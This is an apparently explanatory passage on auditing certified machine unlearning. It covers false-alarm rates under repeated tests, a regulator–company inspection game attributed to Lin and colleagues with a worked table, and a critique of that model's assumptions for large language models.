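Retesting also increases the number of false alarms. With four updates a year and ten tests per update, an honest company would face 40 tests a year and, at the 5% level, would fail at least one in 87% of years. To keep the yearly rate near 5%, each test would need a false alarm rate of about 0.13%. The auditor could also repeat a failed test with new questions and declare a violation only if the second result agrees.

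### When the provider expects an audit

A company that knows it may be audited will decide in advance how thoroughly to unlearn. Lin and colleagues model this decision as a game between a regulator and a company that uses certified unlearning, in which neither side sees the other's choice. The company chooses ε, where a smaller value removes more of the data's influence but makes the model less accurate. The regulator chooses m, the number of inspections, each of which costs c. If any inspection fails, the company pays a fine p and has to unlearn again to a required level ε₀.

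The loss of accuracy is G·η²/ε, where η is the share of the training data that people have asked the company to delete and G is a constant for the model. In the main analysis, which ignores false alarms, the chance of catching the company is

1 − e^(−m·ε)

The regulator adds inspections until one more would cost as much as the extra fines it brings in. This gives

m = ln(p·ε/c) / ε

or no inspections if p·ε is below c. With a fine of 20 and a cost of 1, the regulator doesn't inspect at all when ε is 0.05 or less, because it would catch too few violations to cover the expense. The best number of inspections rises to 7.4 when ε is about 0.14, then falls to 4.6 when ε is 0.5, because each inspection is now so likely to succeed that fewer are enough.

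This is why inspections can fall as deletion requests rise. With more requests, thorough unlearning reduces accuracy more, so the company accepts a larger ε. If the fine is high, ε passes the point beyond which the regulator needs fewer inspections. The table gives solutions to the model's equations with settings from the paper's simulations (G = 2,000, p = 20, c = 1 and ε₀ = 0.1). Fractional numbers of inspections are averages.

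| Share of the data to delete | Company's ε | Inspections | Chance of being caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.08 | 6.2 | 40% |
| 5% | 0.14 | 7.4 | 64% |
| 25% | 0.18 | 7.1 | 72% |

The fall from 7.4 to 7.1 is small enough for a regulator to ignore. Lin and colleagues find the same pattern in practice, with China requiring fewer audits under steep fines while some EU countries increase audits under milder fines. This comparison gives the theory little support, because China and those countries differ in many other ways.

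Their other main result is that the regulator does better by announcing the number of inspections beforehand. In the 5% row, if the regulator commits to about 4.5 inspections, the company relaxes ε to 0.17, and the regulator's income from fines minus its costs rises from about 5.5 to 6.1. Without an announcement, the company would not expect so few inspections, because once it had chosen ε = 0.17, the regulator would gain by inspecting more. Announcing can't leave the regulator worse off in this model, since it could announce the number it would have chosen anyway.

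"Better" refers to the regulator's payoff, which combines its net income with the value it places on a low ε. In this example the announcement saves money but weakens unlearning. Lin and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the regulator gives enough weight to income. A regulator that cares mainly about deletion would announce more inspections and get a smaller ε. The result applies only to announcing the number of inspections. Announcing the questions would let the company prepare answers.

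Some of the assumptions in Lin and colleagues' model fail even for simple machine-learning models. A certificate sets two limits on how often any auditor can catch the company, and the smaller one applies. Lin and colleagues use only one of them and assume that the auditor can reach it. At ε = 0.14, with 5% false alarms and a negligible δ, their formula lets a single test catch the company 17% of the time, but the other limit is 5.8%. An auditor who never raised a false alarm could catch almost nothing. Extra tests of the same model don't help, because the certificate limits everything an auditor can learn from that model, so ten tests together face the same limit as one. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that errors in such tests may be correlated, but the limit holds even if they aren't.

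In the 2% row, the regulator fines the company 40% of the time even though its ε of 0.08 is stricter than the required 0.1, because the model has no level at which a company counts as compliant. The argument for announcing inspections doesn't depend on the detection formula, but the predicted numbers do, and the fall in inspections may too.

Large generative models are even further from meeting the assumptions. The accuracy formula comes from theory for strongly convex losses, and Lin and colleagues checked it on a handwritten-digit classifier with 7,850 weights and 1,000 training examples. They also assume that the regulator knows G, but no provider of a large language model could currently supply a meaningful ε, let alone G.

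For a single person's request, the model leaves out most of what the company would weigh. If the training data contains a billion pages, Hanna Brook's three make η equal to three billionths, and the predicted loss of accuracy is practically zero even if G is a million times larger than in the experiment. In the model, the company would then have no reason to refuse her. In practice, it has to find the pages, pay for the unlearning run and the tests, and accept some damage to what the chatbot knows about the choir, but its payoff in the game includes none of this.
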